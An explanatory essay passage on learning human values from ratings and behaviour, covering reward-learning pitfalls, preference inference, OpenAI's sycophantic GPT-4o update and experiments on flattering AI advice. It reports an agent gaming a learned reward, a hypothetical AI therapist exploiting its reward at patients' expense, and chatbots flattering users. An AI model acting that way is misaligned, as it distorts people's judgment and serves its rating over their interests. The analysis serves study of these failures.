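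The proof covers only this invented world, in which the best state is hard to revisit and an unpleasant one is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely, but admit that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems. Their best real example is an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward function learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded climbing, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

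Anyone watching can see that something has gone wrong on the ladder, but the problem could be less obvious with an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, a case that Marklund and colleagues imagine. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI's reward function gives credit for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the AI gets the most reward by never asking patients to resist for more than a minute.

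In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. In effect, the agent gets a bonus for reaching a promising state and loses it again on leaving. Endless overtime would then earn no bonuses, because it never brings the woman closer to her sister. But the designer has to know which rewards are only bonuses for progress, and a reward model fitted to people's choices doesn't separate those from other rewards.

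### One gambler, four sets of values

An AI system might instead work out what people want by watching everything they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching is enough. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Different combinations of p and R can produce the same behaviour, just as different pairs of numbers can have the same product, so the observer can't work out R from behaviour alone.

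For example, at least four explanations fit the man who plays slot machines every evening:

| What he wants | How he pursues it |
|---|---|
| To play slot machines | Perfectly |
| To avoid slot machines | As badly as possible, always doing what he least wants |
| Nothing | He just acts this way |
| Some fun, and enough money for the rent | Fairly well, except that near misses fool him |

Each explanation can be filled in to match whatever he does in any situation, so further observation will never rule one out.

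Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this measure favours the wrong ones. The explanations in the first three rows require little more than a description of what the man does. The fourth also has to specify his errors, and human errors are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of that difference. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from its exact opposite, in which the man wants the reverse of everything and makes the reverse of every mistake.

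One can easily prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones, and they label this a conjecture. Their argument is convincing, but people still understand one another. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Most of us would assume, for instance, that a man who hides his losses from his wife isn't getting everything he wants.

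Asking the gambler what he wants still requires such assumptions. His answer is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values.

Attempts to solve the problem therefore make different assumptions. The reward model formula assumes that people usually choose what they value more and that their mistakes are random. That works badly for the gambler, because a mistake he repeats every evening looks like a strong preference. Other researchers assume that people have particular kinds of bias, such as impatience, and infer those biases together with people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising early attempt that starts by assuming random mistakes and then adjusts the planner to fit someone whose mistakes are systematic.

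In 2024 Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different assumption, that people judge a stretch of events by the reward in it plus the value of where it ends. If that is right, an assistant would do better to ask people to compare two stretches that end in the same place, because the value of the ending cancels out and the choice depends only on what the person likes for its own sake. The assistant could ask the woman whether she would rather work a day of overtime or take a day off if her savings would be the same either way. She would choose the day off, and the assistant would learn that she doesn't want overtime for its own sake.

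### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery). OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

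OpenAI also decided to release the update because of users' approval. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It later called the decision to release "the wrong call".

OpenAI was using people's approval both to train the model and to check the result. If training has made a model too eager to please, asking people whether it pleases them is unlikely to reveal the problem. The same difficulty arises when psychologists use an animal's learning both to identify a reward and to test whether rewards cause learning. An independent check would have to measure something else, such as whether the advice was sound. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and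 planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people like flattering advice that harms their judgment. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

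| Compared with people who got disapproving replies | Change across the three experiments |
|---|---|
| Rating of the reply's quality | 9–15% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 25–62% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10–28% lower |

Effects on belief and willingness were smallest in the real conversations, where people already knew a lot about the dispute. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI and not a person made them trust the reply less, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much. Some people described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest".

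These results are strong evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less willing to apologize. They are weaker evidence that flattery alone is responsible, because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones. The researchers didn't include a neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people doubt themselves. Also, nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became more confident may have been correct.

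Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared several degrees of agreeableness. They gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and tested how often it agreed with a user's opinions and how often it answered correctly while a user pressed it to accept something else:

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's opinion | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
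| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Flatter strongly | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one version of the model, and another 198 get one version's comments on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the strongly flattering version significantly higher than the model with no instructions. So people may dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery. However, each experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small preference for flattery.

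The instructions had no clear effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the final quality of their emails. This tempers the more alarming results about personal conflicts. Flattery may do little harm when someone wants help wording a complaint about headphones, but much more when she is deciding whether to apologize to a friend.

Agreement can also mislead people without any praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. Suppose the rule is "each number is larger than the last", but a man thinks it is "each number is 2 more than the last". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so he learns nothing from it, but 3, 7, 50 would show him that his rule is too narrow. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and inflated people's confidence as much as one told to confirm their guesses.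 People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule were more likely to find out they were wrong. Someone misled in this way may be grateful for the chatbot's help because it hides his mistake.

### Evidence or definition

Developers should still use feedback, because they could hardly learn otherwise that a particular woman hates overtime or finds a chatbot's explanations confusing. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Feedback probably contributed to the company's mistake with the GPT-4o update, but users' reactions after the release also helped lead the company to withdraw it.

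How much developers can learn from a good rating depends on what else people rate highly. Suppose half of a chatbot's comments on business plans are useful and half are empty flattery. If people give a thumbs-up to 90% of the useful comments and 60% of the flattering ones, a thumbs-up raises the probability that a comment was useful from 50% to 60%. If they give a thumbs-up to 95% of the flattering comments instead, it lowers that probability to about 49%. Developers therefore can't interpret the rating without assuming something about how flattery affects people, and Armstrong and Mindermann say assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

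Developers who use ratings as evidence of what people value can improve the ratings by asking better questions, like the one about overtime with savings held equal. They can also ask people to judge advice about a quarrel again after hearing the other person's side, or a month later, when a man who enjoyed hearing that he needn't apologize may have lost a friend.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) suggests how people might later judge an AI's flattery. Some ChatGPT users lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized that their confidence was based on flattery. Others valued the validation, and some said it had helped their mental health. These are users' own accounts, so they can't show how common either reaction is, but they show that developers shouldn't assume everyone will regret being flattered.

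Later judgments can be wrong too. A woman may regret good advice because she was unlucky, and a man who never discovers that a chatbot flattered him won't regret the flattery. Feedback can also shape the standards people use when they reflect, as it did for the woman whose sect rewarded obedience. But a judgment based on more information is usually better evidence of what someone values than a click a few seconds after reading an answer.

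If approval is the same thing as value, corrections like these make no sense, because the GPT-4o update was better for as long as people preferred it, and OpenAI can't have made a mistake by releasing it. If approval is only evidence of value, the update may have been worse from the start, even while users were giving it good ratings.

The definition's one attraction is that it seems to stop developers from overruling people. This is a serious worry, because a company that says "our users like this, but it's bad for them" may be right, or may be imposing its own tastes on millions of people. But developers still have discretion under the definition, because people's feedback conflicts. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI, yet their own participants were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant.

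One person's feedback can also conflict. Suppose a novelist tells her assistant on Monday to be blunt about her manuscript, then gives it a thumbs-down on Friday when it says the middle third drags. Defining her values by her feedback gives a developer no way to choose between the instruction and the thumbs-down. A developer who treats both as evidence of her values can consider what produced them. On Monday she was thinking about what would help the book, but on Friday she may have reacted only because the criticism stung. She may instead have decided that the criticism was wrong, so the assistant should ask her.
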